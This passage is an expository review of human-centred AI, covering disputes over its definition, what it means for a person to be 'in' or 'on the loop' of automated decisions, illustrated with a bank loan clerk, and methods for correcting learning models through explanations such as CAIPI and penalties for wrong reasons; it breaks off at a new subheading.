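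Adding a person to a process does not necessarily give them control over it. In the office with the printed table, for example, a person does all the work but has almost no control.

High automation and high human control can coexist in everyday technology. A phone camera sets the focus and exposure, and the photographer looks at the picture and takes another if it is bad. But not every task allows both, since an airbag, for example, has to open before a driver could approve it.

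The photographer, like the people who trained the Crayons image classifier, can see the result at once and so needs no explanation. But the clerk never finds out whether an applicant he refused would have repaid, so he needs some other basis for overruling the score. An explanation might provide one.

The two dimensions don't specify whose control counts. The hospital's system could score high on both because of the doctor's powers, even if the patient has very little say. Researchers also disagree about how far to treat AI as a partner. Xu thinks AI systems may become collaborators, but reports Shneiderman's concern that the idea of a human-AI team could lead people to lose control. Xu responds that people must keep the leading role and make the final decisions.

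#### What the field agrees on

*Six Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence Grand Challenges* (Ozmen Garibay, Winslow and colleagues, 2023) describes how 26 specialists from universities, industry and government, including Shneiderman, tried to agree on an agenda in 2021. They answered a questionnaire about obstacles and opportunities, then grouped and ranked the answers. They presented the results at a conference in July, and at a closed meeting the next day the participants reduced the list to six challenges.

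The six are to develop AI that serves human wellbeing, is responsible, respects privacy, follows human-centred methods of design and evaluation, has proper governance and oversight, and respects the way people think. Wellbeing is the overall purpose, and the other five are principles, processes or results that serve it. The organisers found volunteers through professional networks, so the agreement shows what committed researchers in the field have in common, but it is weak evidence that anyone else would choose the same six.

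The specialists admit that wellbeing is hard to define. In one tradition it consists of pleasant feelings and satisfaction with life, in another of meaning and self-realisation. The hospital's patients could be healthier and happier by the first standard and still be worse off by the second, because they have less say in decisions about their own lives. Ozmen Garibay and colleagues also warn that explanation methods can be too complex for users and lead them to trust a system too much, so more explanation does not automatically make a system more human-centred.

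Schmager, Pappas and Vassilakopoulou (2025), in *Understanding Human-Centred AI*, reviewed how the field defines itself and divided what they found into purposes, values and properties. The purposes are augmentation (extending what people can do), automation and AI autonomy. The values concern ethics, safety and performance, and the properties are oversight, comprehension and integrity. Explainability fits best under comprehension, as a property a system should have to serve a further purpose.

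An earlier review of the field gives explainability a larger place. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) reports that Capel and Brereton analysed more than 250 studies and found four main themes: explainable AI, human-centred design and evaluation, human-AI teaming, and ethical AI. The two reviews are compatible, since researchers can study explainability intensively as a means without making it the goal. But a field whose purposes include both extending human abilities and making AI autonomous excludes very little. Shneiderman's demand for human direction is one position within human-centred AI, and other researchers could use the name without accepting that demand.

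### What the critics dispute

Sigfrids, Leikas and colleagues (2023), in *Human-centricity in AI governance*, argue that policymakers took an idea from product design without adapting it. Human-centred design developed to improve people's immediate experience of using a product, and it treats people as users. A government also has to consider people who never use the system, and effects on work, democracy and the environment that usability tests would not reveal. At the bank, the user is the clerk, so the bank could improve the software for years without asking the applicant anything.

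Sigfrids and colleagues add that respect for rights is only a minimum and does not guarantee that people flourish. They also argue that such a vague term is of little practical use to governments and invites "ethics washing", the use of ethical language to make unchanged practices look good. They want policy to combine the user's point of view with those of communities and society.

The EU documents are broader than this criticism suggests. Societal and environmental wellbeing is one of the seven requirements, and the European Audiovisual Observatory (2019), summarising the guidelines, notes that developers should consider society and the environment as stakeholders throughout a system's life. Sigfrids and colleagues themselves acknowledge that the expert group aimed to look beyond the user. A minimum also has advantages, since a court can enforce a right against discrimination but could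 hardly enforce a duty on a bank to make its customers flourish. The criticism is more convincing on participation, because the Commission only calls it "advisable" to consult the people a system may affect.

#### Objections to "the human"

Other critics draw on the French philosopher Michel Foucault, who argued in *The Order of Things* that "man", as both the one who studies and the thing studied, is a recent invention that may one day disappear. They reason that calling some values more human than others requires a fixed idea of human nature. Because such ideas have changed throughout history, and people have used them to treat others as less than human, the critics consider "the human" an unsafe guide for technology. They also call machine-centred AI a straw man, since nobody claims to practise it, and find it odd to prescribe more human control to fix bias that came from human data and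 choices.

*What Does 'Human-Centred AI' Mean?* (2025) makes the related argument that all AI is necessarily human-centred because it involves human cognition. Krištofík reports that Luciano Floridi, a philosopher who sat on the High-Level Expert Group, similarly called its human-centric approach both "anachronistic" and "trivially true".

A defender can answer most of these objections. People build and use every AI system, but systems can differ in whose interests they serve. A developer who judges a credit model only by its accuracy is machine-centred in practice, even if she calls her work human-centred. Developers can ask refused applicants what went wrong for them without having a theory of human nature. People can also correct a bias that others caused. An auditor, for example, may notice a pattern in old loan records that the clerks who made them never saw.

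The Foucauldian critics' objection is harder to answer, however, because they trace many harms to the practice of sorting people into categories. A clerk with complete control over a credit score is still sorting people, so more human control would not satisfy someone who objects to the sorting itself.

*Making sense of the 'Human' in human-centered AI* (2025) identifies five characteristics of "the human" in prominent texts on the subject: universalism, individualism, instrumentalism, psychologism and exceptionalism. Roughly, the human in these texts is the same everywhere, stands alone, uses things as means to ends, consists mainly of mental states and abilities, and is set apart from the rest of nature. The paper contrasts this view with that of the political theorist Hannah Arendt, who held that human existence is essentially political. The loan applicant, for example, is also a citizen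 who might want to argue with others about whether banks should score people at all, a question that a study of how well she understands her score would not address.

A simplified picture of the human is good enough for many purposes. An engineer who wants to know whether a clerk will notice a warning needs psychology more than political theory. Individualism is also useful, because a right that belongs to one person protects her even when most people would ignore her case. The simplification does harm when an organisation treats a successful user study as proof that it should introduce the system.

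#### Whose interests, and only human ones?

Tanja Kubes, a researcher at the Freie Universität Berlin, asks which people the field has put at the centre. In *Dismantling Human-Centred AI*, Kubes (2025) calls its frameworks Eurocentric in their assumptions about knowledge, androcentric (centred on men) in their design, and anthropocentric in their ethics. Kubes believes that efficiency and market value drive the field, and that marginalised communities and non-human life bear the ecological harm. In a related paper, Kubes describes human-centred AI as "largely reactive" because it responds to harms without addressing their structural causes, and proposes a feminist framework to go further.

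Some of the evidence supports Kubes's view. The Commission openly wanted a brand. The organisers tried to include members of under-represented groups, but the 26 specialists all came from North America, Europe and Asia. Ozmen Garibay and colleagues also report that electronic health records over-represent white and higher-income patients. If the hospital's system learned from such records, poorer patients could have benefited little or not at all, even though strokes fell overall.

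But a supporter of human-centred AI could accept all of this as a reason to do it better. The Commission already recommends diverse design teams, and the hospital could publish its stroke figures by income and ethnicity. Kubes also makes the stronger claim that human-centred AI intensifies global inequality. Showing that would require a comparison with AI developed without the approach, and knowing who sat on an expert panel doesn't provide one.

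Krištofík develops the charge of anthropocentrism at greater length, arguing that the expert group's definition gives humans a unique moral status without justifying it. The definition mentions other living beings as part of the "human ecosystem", which suggests that they matter because they sustain people. It also defines the human in opposition to the machine. Krištofík concludes that this way of thinking obstructs the AI Act's own aims, including environmental protection, and proposes that the law start instead from networks of human and non-human actors. In support, Krištofík cites a study of courts by Gualdi and Cordella, in which accountability improved when AI was fully incorporated into judges' work instead of being kept as an outside tool.

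The Commission's statement is less exclusive than this suggests, because the Commission asks developers to consider the effects of AI on "other sentient beings" without requiring these beings to be useful to people. Battaglia's *A Tale of Two Anthropocentric Abstractions* (2026) supports a deeper reply. Battaglia criticises the EU's approach but also looks for a better kind of human-centredness, drawing on the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza to shift attention from human privilege to responsibility. People can be responsible for their actions because they can control them in the light of reasons. On this view, giving humans a central place would also give them duties towards animals and the environment.

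The need to hold someone responsible is also a good reason to keep distinguishing people from machines. The refused applicant needs someone to answer for the decision, and a network of human and non-human actors cannot compensate her. Courts may well work better when judges and AI systems are closely integrated, but the law can still hold the judges responsible.

### Which parts can be tested

Human control is probably the easiest part to test. The bank can mix deliberately wrong scores in with the real ones and count how many the clerks catch. It can also check whether decisions improve when the clerks overrule the model. An organisation can test whether a system is designed around users' needs by watching them try to do their work with it. For both tests, it has to specify which people it means, because a hospital that tests its software only on doctors doesn't find out whether patients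 have a say.

Deciding whether an AI system respects rights takes judgement as well as measurement. Statistics can show that a bank refuses one group more often than another, but a court has to decide whether the difference is unlawful discrimination. Respect for rights is still a commitment with consequences, because the bank can lose the case. But those consequences come from the law, and would follow even if the bank had never called its system human-centric.

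A claim that an AI system improves human wellbeing can be tested once someone has chosen a measure, a group and a period, as in "fewer strokes in every income group within two years". Without those choices, the claim can almost never be shown to be false, because nearly any system improves something for somebody. Statements that AI should serve humanity, or that people belong at its centre, express aims. They may help a court interpret the AI Act, and people can argue about whether the aims are good, but no observation of a system could show that the statements are false.

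Calling AI "human-centric" also leaves open how much weight each claim should get when they conflict. The hospital could set a standard itself, for example by promising in advance to withdraw its system if fewer than nine in ten patients can name another treatment their doctor offered.

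## When does a person count as being in the loop?

A bank that promises to keep a human in the loop could mean any of four people. An annotator labels old loan files so that a model can learn from them. A customer marks a chatbot's answer as wrong, and engineers use that feedback in the next round of training. A clerk has to sign before a refusal goes out. A manager can reverse any refusal but usually doesn't. Of the four, only the clerk would delay today's decisions by being absent.

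Software teams use the phrase just as loosely. In *Exploring Human-in-the-Loop Themes in AI Application Development*, Suksakul, Kittichaikoonkij and colleagues (2026) list labelling, buttons for accepting or rejecting a suggestion, and rules that send uncertain cases to a person. They analysed diaries that two engineers kept while building a customer-support chatbot, and interviewed eight AI specialists. They found that people negotiated who had authority over a decision as they worked, often outside their formal roles. A company can therefore have many people "in the loop" and still be unsure who may overrule the system.

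### Learning and running

The annotator and the chatbot customer influence a system while it learns, and the clerk and the manager act while it runs. If the annotator left the bank, the model would still score applicants using what it learned from her labels. The clerk's signature settles one application but doesn't change the model unless someone feeds the decision back into training.

In machine learning, "human in the loop" typically refers to annotators or reviewers who take part in training, evaluation or operation, according to *Human In The Loop*, an explainer from the engineering association IEEE. In the 2019 roadmap, Crowley mostly means learning, along with reasoning and planning that a person and a system do together. One method is active learning, in which the system asks a person to label the examples it is least sure about. Crowley discusses control over a running system separately,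 writing that users should keep the final say over their interaction with AI.

Crowley also wants systems that learn, plan and act in a continuous cycle, which would make it harder to separate correcting a decision from training the model. A clerk's correction could settle one application and also change the next applicant's score. It would still make sense to consider the two effects separately, because a correction that is right for one applicant may make the model less accurate for others.

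Lawmakers focus on systems already in use, since that is when decisions affect people. The High-Level Expert Group's 2019 guidelines, which the web page *Human Agency and Oversight* reproduces in part, contain three terms for human oversight.

| Term in the guidelines | Meaning | Example at the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop | People can intervene in every decision cycle | The clerk can step into any application |
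| Human on the loop | People can intervene while designers develop the system, and they monitor it in operation | A risk team helps to set up the model and watches its refusal rate |
| Human in command | People can oversee the system's overall activity, including its wider effects, and decide when and how to use it, if at all | The board decides whether to score applicants |

The expert group added that intervention in every cycle is often neither possible nor desirable. A more basic problem with its definition is the word "can". The manager can reverse every refusal, so she would count as in the loop, even though the bank would run well without her.

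Other definitions disagree on whether the manager is in the loop. The Spanish government's data portal, datos.gob.es (2026), describes a human in the loop as someone who validates or corrects the system's suggestion before anything happens, which would exclude her. *How Much Automation Does a Data Scientist Want?* (2021) counts a person as out of the loop only under full automation. One level below that, the system runs by itself but people may intervene at any time, so she would be in the loop.

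### Gates and switches

In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) propose to settle such disputes by looking at the person's causal role instead of their position. They consider only running systems, and in effect ask what would happen if the person did nothing.

Under Baum and Laux's first definition, a person H is in the loop of a decision process P if and only if no possible run of P can effectively generate a decision output unless H contributes. H's role is then constitutive, and they compare it to a gate. For example, a bank clerk is a gate if no letter can leave the bank until he signs it.

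Under their second definition, H is on the loop of P if and only if every default run of P effectively generates a decision output, and in some possible run H intervenes and so prevents, modifies or overrides either P itself or what the output would otherwise have been. A default run is one in which nobody outside the primary process steps in, and a "decision" is any output, including a prediction or a recommendation. This role is corrective, and they compare it to a switch. In both definitions, H must also have the role because the condition is met.

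A manager who reverses one refusal in 500 is a necessary cause of only that approval, while a clerk who must act on every file before a result is issued is a necessary cause of all 500 results. A single file that a person changed may look the same in both cases. To tell them apart, an auditor has to find out whether files that nobody touches still produce a result.

Whether a person counts as being in the loop can depend on a single setting. In a developer guide from the software company Temporal, an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks by itself, proposes an action. If the action is risky, the program waits for a person's approval and cancels the action if the person refuses or doesn't answer in time. If a developer changed the program so that silence meant consent, the person would see the same button, but risky actions would go ahead unless the person refused in time.

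Cancelling is not always neutral, however. If a loan application lapses because no clerk signed it within a month, the applicant has in effect been refused, though no person decided to refuse. The clerk's approval is then needed to grant a loan but not to refuse one, and a bank that describes him as in the loop should specify which decisions it means.

#### The ten levels of automation

Engineers have long described the division of work between people and machines on a scale that goes back to *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of remote-controlled underwater vehicles. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (Shneiderman, 2020) reprints the scale's ten levels as Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens worded them in 2000. Baum and Laux discuss only the step from level 5 to level 6, but their distinction also applies to the other levels.

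| Level | What the computer does | The person's role |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | Decides and acts alone |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options | Gate: has to choose |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Gate: has to choose |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Gate: has to choose |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Gate: has to approve |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | Switch: can stop the action |
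| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | Can correct afterwards |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person if asked | Can correct afterwards, after asking |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person if it decides to | Can correct afterwards, if informed |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person | None while the system runs |

Baum and Laux say that the person's role changes in kind, and not only in degree, between levels 5 and 6, because the person's absence has different effects. If the clerk falls ill at level 5, the letters pile up on his desk and the bank has a delay. At level 6, they all go out when the time for a veto runs out, and any mistakes in them go uncorrected.

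Shneiderman treats automation and human control as separate dimensions, and objects that the scale puts them on a single line. Even Sheridan was surprised at how seriously people took the levels. Parasuraman and colleagues had already refined the scale by dividing work into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The bank might automate the first two and leave the last two to the clerk.

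Baum and Laux see their distinction as an addition to the scale, which researchers still use. *A Scoping Review of Mixed Initiative Visual Analytics in the Automation Renaissance* (2025) applied the scale to software in which a person and a computer take turns analysing data, and found only five of the ten levels in use. At the highest of the five, the computer acted on its own and then informed the user.

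### When the correction comes

People on the loop can act at three times. In synchronous correction, they watch the system as it runs and can stop an output before it takes effect. In asynchronous correction, they review logs or samples later and change how the system treats future cases. In anticipatory correction, they set limits in advance, for example by forbidding the bank's system from refusing anyone who has banked there for twenty years.

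The support staff in Suksakul and colleagues' chatbot project seem to have worked asynchronously. They recorded questions the chatbot had failed to answer and updated the topics it drew on, which improved later answers but came too late to stop the bad ones. Similarly, if a bank audited its refusals every Friday, that week's applicants would gain nothing unless the bank also reopened their cases.

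The distinction depends on whether the person can act before the output takes effect, however long that takes. Baum and Laux therefore count a batch review that precedes the release of decisions as synchronous correction with a delay. Their example seems to conflict with their own definitions, because they describe decisions that go out "only after batch review". If the reviewer has to release the batch, she is in the loop. She is on the loop only if the decision letters go out on Friday evening unless she pulls some of them.

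To distinguish setting limits in advance from ordinary design, Baum and Laux require that the limits apply to a system already in operation, fit a particular place of use, and remain open to revision in light of results. The bank can change its twenty-year rule after a bad quarter, for example, whereas a choice that nobody can revisit counts as design. They expect such limits to matter most for AI agents that act too fast for anyone to follow.

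### Thinking with a system or through it

Two people in the same causal position can reach their judgements in different ways, so Baum and Laux add a second dimension. In complementary intelligence, the person and the system each reach their own result, and the process combines the two. In breast cancer screening, for instance, software marks suspicious areas, and a radiologist studies the image and the patient's history before deciding on further tests. In hybrid intelligence, the person's judgement partly consists of what the system represents to her, so that she could not, even in principle, have formed the same judgement by independent means.

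| | Complementary | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| **In the loop** | A judge weighs a risk score alongside her own legal reasoning | A surgeon operates with a display that projects tissue boundaries she could not otherwise see |
| **On the loop** | An operator watches warehouse robots on camera and steps in when she sees a problem | An intensive-care doctor can override a warning system that has gradually shaped her idea of a dangerous case |

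The words "in principle" make this test easy to pass. The loan clerk could read the whole form and judge the applicant himself, so he and the model are complementary. But with forty files a day, he may start with the 52 and look for reasons to agree with it. Experiments by Green and Chen, which Baum and Laux cite, showed that risk scores changed people's decisions and sometimes made those decisions worse or less fair. Baum and Laux accept that the difference is one of degree.

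The doctor's position is the most worrying of the four. Her job is to catch what the system misses, but she has learned to assess patients the way the system does. If it regularly makes errors with one kind of patient, she may have learned to make the same errors.

### Hard cases

#### A routine signature

Under the first definition, a clerk who signs 200 refusals a day without reading them is in the loop, because no refusal takes effect until he signs. The European Data Protection Supervisor (2025), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, calls human oversight meaningful only if a person's active involvement improves decisions, and contrasts this with a procedural formality or a symbolic gesture. By that standard the clerk's signature is a formality, so being in the loop doesn't guarantee meaningful oversight.

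#### A watcher who never intervenes

An operator who watches a system for a year and never intervenes has changed none of its outputs. She may still have been a good safeguard, if she would have stopped a bad output and none occurred. Baum and Laux hold that this makes her watching valuable, although it makes no causal difference to any particular result.

Nobody can tell from the year's records whether she would have reacted. The US aviation regulator, the FAA, warns in a design standard that people cannot stay aware of a system passively, and that less active involvement may slow their responses in emergencies and gradually erode their skills. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) adds that turning active controllers into passive monitors is especially problematic when others still hold them responsible for the outcome. An organisation that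 relies on a passive monitor like her should test her with planted errors.

#### A car that asks and a car that brakes

Baum and Laux use the example of a car that changes lanes only if the driver confirms, picks its own route around traffic unless the driver overrides it, and brakes by itself in an emergency. The driver is in the loop for lane changes and on the loop for routes. During emergency braking she is neither in nor on the loop, because she has no time to react. If she can adjust the brakes' sensitivity beforehand, she has anticipatory influence over them. Shneiderman accepts full computer control for devices of this kind, such as anti-lock brakes and pacemakers, provided designers test them extensively and monitor them in use.

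Asking whether the car's driver is in the loop therefore makes sense only for a specified process, and a manufacturer could choose the process that gives the most favourable answer.

#### The loan clerk

The bank faces the same temptation. The clerk is in the loop for the loan decision but not for the score, because the model produced the 52 without him. If he always follows the score, scoring is the process that matters to the applicant. In a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision.

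Mixed arrangements can fit neither definition. Suppose the computer approves every score above 70, refuses every score below 50 and sends the rest to the clerk. He is not in the loop of the whole process, because it settles many applications without him. He is not on the loop either, because the second definition requires every default run to produce a decision, and applications in the middle band get none until he acts. The solution is to treat the middle band as a separate process. The bank could then truthfully say that it has a human in the loop for, for example, 30% of applications.

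The definitions also suit roles better than individuals. If any of six clerks may sign, the signature is necessary but no particular clerk is. Some of the banks in the ECB workshops used "human in the loop" to mean an employee who explains the decision to a customer. Under these definitions, that employee is neither in the loop nor on it, because explaining a refusal neither produces nor corrects it.

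### Why being in the loop is not oversight

Baum and Laux define a human overseer of a process as someone who is systematically prepared, and in a position, to consciously monitor its operations and intervene where necessary, and who thereby serves to reduce the risks from AI substantially. They admit that "substantially" is hard to specify, since no one knows in advance how safe is safe enough. The clerk with 200 signatures a day fails this test because he monitors nothing. A trained manager who sees only unusual cases but has the authority to stop the whole system could pass it, even if no individual decision requires her involvement. EU law requires effective oversight of this second kind for high-risk systems.

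Baum and Laux conclude from this that oversight always implies a role on the loop, but their definition of an overseer does not quite establish that. A clerk who must sign every file, reads each one carefully and refuses to sign the bad ones appears to meet all the definition's conditions, yet he is also a gate in the process. Baum and Laux would answer that he holds two roles at once, as part of the process and as its critic. This distinction is partly a choice of words, but it is useful because the two roles can conflict.

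The clerk is part of the process he oversees. He has to get through his files, but he also ought to stop and report that the model treats self-employed applicants oddly, even though doing so delays the work and casts doubt on refusals he has already signed. Working on the cases every day keeps him more alert and familiar with them than a distant monitor would be, but it also makes it harder for him to look at the process from outside.

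When nobody else is available, Baum and Laux suggest two remedies, though neither removes the tension. An organisation can add layers of oversight, so that the clerk checks single decisions, another department looks for patterns across thousands of them, and a third layer checks compliance with the law. Designers can also make disagreement visible, for instance by alerting the clerk whenever his decision differs from an independent benchmark such as a simple points table.

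### What each person needs to understand

The survey materials in *How Much Automation Does a Data Scientist Want?* distinguish five things an explanation can cover: what the system can do, how it works, why it gave a particular output, what would have changed that output, and how confident it is. The people around the bank's model need different items from this list, and some need information that isn't on it.

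| Arrangement | What the person needs to understand | Explanation that could matter |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator labelling examples | What each label means | Why the system is asking about this example |
| User correcting a model | What the system got wrong, and what a correction will change | Local reasons, in terms the user can correct |
| Clerk who must sign | What the score includes and leaves out, and how far to trust it here | Local reasons and a measure of confidence |
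| Manager who can veto in real time | Which cases deserve attention in the time available | Warnings and confidence first, then brief reasons |
| Auditor who reviews later | Patterns across many decisions | Global explanations, alongside logs and repayment records |
| Person who sets limits in advance | How the system would behave under other settings | What-if explanations and test results |
| Board in command | What the system is for and whom it affects | How it works in outline, with evidence about results |

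The annotator can do her job without knowing anything about the model. The case for explaining individual outputs is strongest for the clerk, provided he has the time and authority to act on the explanation. For the manager, a long explanation of each decision could do harm by using up the time she has to stop a decision.

People who think through a system also need a way to check it independently. The surgeon's display could show an explanation for every boundary it draws, but the explanation would come from the same images and software as the boundary, so she could not use it as an independent check. She would learn more about a possible error by briefly switching the display off and comparing the boundary with the tissue in front of her or, where the boundary lies beneath the surface, by taking a separate scan.

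## How can people correct a learning system through its explanations?

If an explanation shows a loan clerk that postcode lowered an applicant's score, several methods let him cross out the postcode. An algorithm then changes the model so that postcode counts for less. The HumanE AI roadmap called for this kind of feedback in 2019, when the main methods already existed. *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* (Teso, Stammer and colleagues, 2022), an overview of these methods, says that people can use them to teach a model from scratch or to repair an existing one.

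### Explanations that users can edit

In *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (2015), Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues describe EluciDebug, a program they built to look like email software and sort messages into hockey and baseball folders. It shows the words behind each prediction and a bar chart of every word the classifier uses. Users can add or delete words, drag a bar to make a word count for more, and undo any change.

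The classifier, naive Bayes, suits this design because it works by counting words. It estimates how likely a word is in a folder as

Pr(word | folder) = (p + F) / (Σp + ΣF)

where F is how often the word occurs in the folder's training messages, p is a number of imaginary extra occurrences, usually 1, and the sums run over all the words the classifier knows. Suppose it knows 50 words, which occur 100 times in the hockey folder, and "stanley" accounts for two of those. The estimate is 3/150, or 2%. If a user who is thinking of the Stanley Cup drags the bar up until p is 4, the estimate rises to 6/153, or about 3.9%, and messages with that word move towards the hockey folder.

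Kulesza and colleagues gave the program only ten labelled messages and asked 77 people with little or no programming experience to make its predictions as accurate as they could in 30 minutes. Forty used the full program, while the other 37 saw no explanations and could correct it only by putting messages in the right folder. The table gives F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and fall when a classifier puts messages in a folder where they don't belong or leaves out ones that do.

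| | Explanations and word editing | Labelling only |
|---|---|---|
| Messages labelled per person | 47 | 182 |
| F1 gain per action | 0.34% | 0.16% |
| Final F1 with a short list of words | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| Final F1 with all words | 0.87 | 0.94 |

For the last row, the researchers retrained the classifiers on every word in the labelled messages. The people who only labelled then had the better classifiers, because they had supplied almost four times as many labels, but they never did when the groups were compared after equal numbers of actions. Explanations therefore saved effort, but the best classifiers came from people who had seen none. The experiment also can't separate the benefit of seeing explanations from that of editing words, because the same 40 people got both.

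### The loop, step by step

EluciDebug depends on a model simple enough to show in full. Teso and Kersting (2018), in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, extended the idea to opaque models and called it explanatory interactive learning. Their method, CAIPI, adds explanations to active learning:

1. The program picks an unlabelled case, typically one where the model is unsure.
2. The model predicts an answer, and LIME lists the inputs that counted most.
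3. A person checks both. If the answer is wrong, she supplies the right one. If the answer is right but a listed input should not have counted, she marks that input.
4. The program turns each mark into new training examples, which are copies of the case with the marked input changed and the answer kept.
5. The algorithm retrains the model on the larger dataset, and the loop starts again.

Suppose the bank's model correctly predicts that a past customer repaid, and LIME lists her income and postcode as the main influences on the prediction. The clerk marks the postcode as irrelevant. The program then adds five copies of her file to the training data, each with a random postcode and the label "repaid". A model that relies on postcode now fits the data less well.

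Labels alone cannot correct a model that gives the right answer for the wrong reason. Teso and Kersting demonstrated this with small coloured images and two possible rules for classifying them, one about the corners and one about the top row. Every image satisfied both rules or neither, so no number of labels could reveal which rule the teacher had in mind. Marking irrelevant pixels steered one type of classifier towards whichever rule the researchers chose, but had little effect on another type that was poorly suited to rules about a few pixels. A correction therefore works only if the model can represent what the person means.

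In a larger test, the researchers put a small patch in a corner of each of 70,000 pictures of clothing. The patch's shade indicated the type of garment in the training pictures but was random in the test pictures. A neural network trained without corrections got 48% of the test pictures right. Adding one altered copy of each training picture raised this to 82%, and adding three raised it to 85%.

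A program that never made mistakes supplied all these corrections. The human participants were 17 students who only watched a simulated model learn. When they saw its predictions alone, 35% believed it had learned the correct rule. With the same predictions, this rose to 65% when they also saw explanations that converged on that rule, and fell to 12% when the explanations did not. The students could evidently use explanations to notice when the model gave right answers for the wrong reasons, but the study didn't test whether they could correct those reasons.

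### A penalty for the wrong reasons

Instead of adding examples, a developer can change what the training algorithm tries to minimise. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, add a penalty to the usual prediction error whenever the model is sensitive to an input that a person has marked as irrelevant. In slightly condensed notation, their loss function is

L = E + λ₁ Σₙ Σⱼ (Aₙⱼ · ∂F/∂xₙⱼ)² + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ²

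Here E is the prediction error. Aₙⱼ is 1 if someone has marked input j as irrelevant for case n, and 0 otherwise. The derivative ∂F/∂xₙⱼ measures how much the model's output F changes when that input changes slightly. Ross and colleagues use the summed logarithms of the predicted probabilities as F. λ₁ sets the strength of the penalty, and the last term is a standard one that keeps the parameters θ small.

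A linear credit score might be 0.8 × income + 0.6 × postcode, where "postcode" stands for the past repayment rate in the applicant's area and both inputs are on a common scale. The clerk marks postcode. A change in postcode changes the score by 0.6 times as much, so with λ₁ = 1 the penalty is 0.6² = 0.36. Income adds nothing to the penalty because the clerk did not mark it.

Training then lowers the postcode weight. If 0.8 and 0.6 were the best-fitting weights, only the penalty affects the first step, with a slope of 2 × 0.6 = 1.2. A step of size 0.1 cuts the postcode weight by 0.12 to 0.48, and the penalty drops to 0.23. As the weight falls, the predictions get worse, and the prediction error increasingly counteracts the penalty. With squared error and unrelated inputs, the weight settles at 0.6 / (1 + λ₁), which is 0.3 when the penalty strength λ₁ is 1. A strength of 9 would bring the weight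 down to 0.06.

Now suppose the form also records the branch where the applicant banks, and most people use a branch near home. Nobody has marked the branch, so the model can use it freely.

| Situation | Income | Postcode | Branch | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the correction | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.36 |
| After it, branch unrelated to postcode | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.09 |
| After it, correlation of 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.01 |
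| After it, branch an exact stand-in | 0.8 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |

In the last row the penalty is gone, but every applicant gets the same score as before. An explanation of the new model would list no postcode, so the clerk would probably think his correction had worked. For it to work, he would also have to mark the branch, which he would do only if he suspected it.

The bank could also delete the postcode column, but that would leave the same loophole. The penalty is more useful where an input matters in some cases and not in others, as with the pixels of a photograph. Ross and colleagues also prefer a soft penalty because people's marks may be imprecise.

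Researchers tested the method on handwritten digits with a grey square in one corner. The square's shade depended on the digit during training but was random in the test. The network scored 99.6% in training and 55% in the test. When it was penalised for relying on the squares, its test accuracy rose to about 96%, the level the same network reached on normal digits. But the researchers had planted the squares, so they knew exactly what to mark.

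Results on real data were less clear-cut. Ross and colleagues trained a series of networks, penalising each for using the inputs that earlier ones had relied on most. Accuracy often stayed high while the reasons changed, probably because real datasets contain the same information in several forms. The researchers see this as useful, since an expert who can't state the right reason in advance could inspect several accurate models and choose one. But a clerk who wants to remove a particular reason faces the branch problem again, because the network may get the same information from other inputs.

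### A case from plant science

Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020) describe the best-known application to a real scientific problem in *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*. They trained a neural network to tell healthy sugar beet leaves from diseased ones in images that record many wavelengths of light. It reached 99% accuracy, which seemed too high for a hard task. Heat maps explaining its predictions showed that, for diseased samples, the network relied on the agar, the gel on which the leaf discs lay. The gel reflected light differently under infected leaves.

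A plant biologist judged that the background was always a wrong reason for a prediction, and the researchers penalised the network for using it. Accuracy on the original images fell to 95%, but the network now used the leaf and often the disease spots. To test the correction, the researchers replaced the agar in the test images with neutral values. The correction raised accuracy from 81% to 87% with one kind of replacement, and from 50%, which is chance level, to 82% with another. The method worked less well on ordinary colour photographs, where no setting completely stopped the network from using the background.

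The biologist's contribution was important but small. She made one general judgement, which a computer applied to every image, instead of going through cases one at a time as the loop describes. Explanations were essential for discovering the fault, because nobody had planned to test the agar. After that, the penalty needed only her judgement and an internal measure of sensitivity, so nobody had to read another explanation for the training to work.

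### Correcting concepts

A concept bottleneck model, which Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, lets people edit concepts they understand rather than pixels. One part of the model, g, turns an input x into a short list of these concepts, and another part, f, predicts the answer from that list alone, so that y = f(g(x)). If g wrongly marks a bird's "striped chest" as absent, a user can switch it on, and f immediately recalculates the species.

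At a bank, g might output "irregular income" from an applicant's bank statements. A clerk who knew that her employer had changed its payday could correct that entry. This would fix her score but not the model, so the next applicant with the same employer would need the same correction. The clerk also couldn't enter a fact for which the model has no concept, such as a better-paid job starting next month.

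Researchers have usually tested such edits without people. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes the standard procedure, in which a program replaces predicted concepts with the true ones and measures the gain. In *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), simulated edits raised accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, from 81.74% to 87.06%, but made 2.67% of the previously correct answers wrong.

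Other recent tests have found limits to editing a model's concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026), a benchmark built on pictures of robots, found that edits can make models less accurate when an automated method produced the list of concepts. When the list lacked an important concept, the shape of the robots' feet, perfect edits to the other concepts did not make any of three more flexible designs more accurate than an ordinary neural network. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) reports that in some models, information bypasses the concepts and still affects the prediction, and that these models respond less to edits. Models that respond more also lose more accuracy when an edit is wrong, so developers face a trade-off when they try to increase the effect of correct edits.

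#### When real people make the edits

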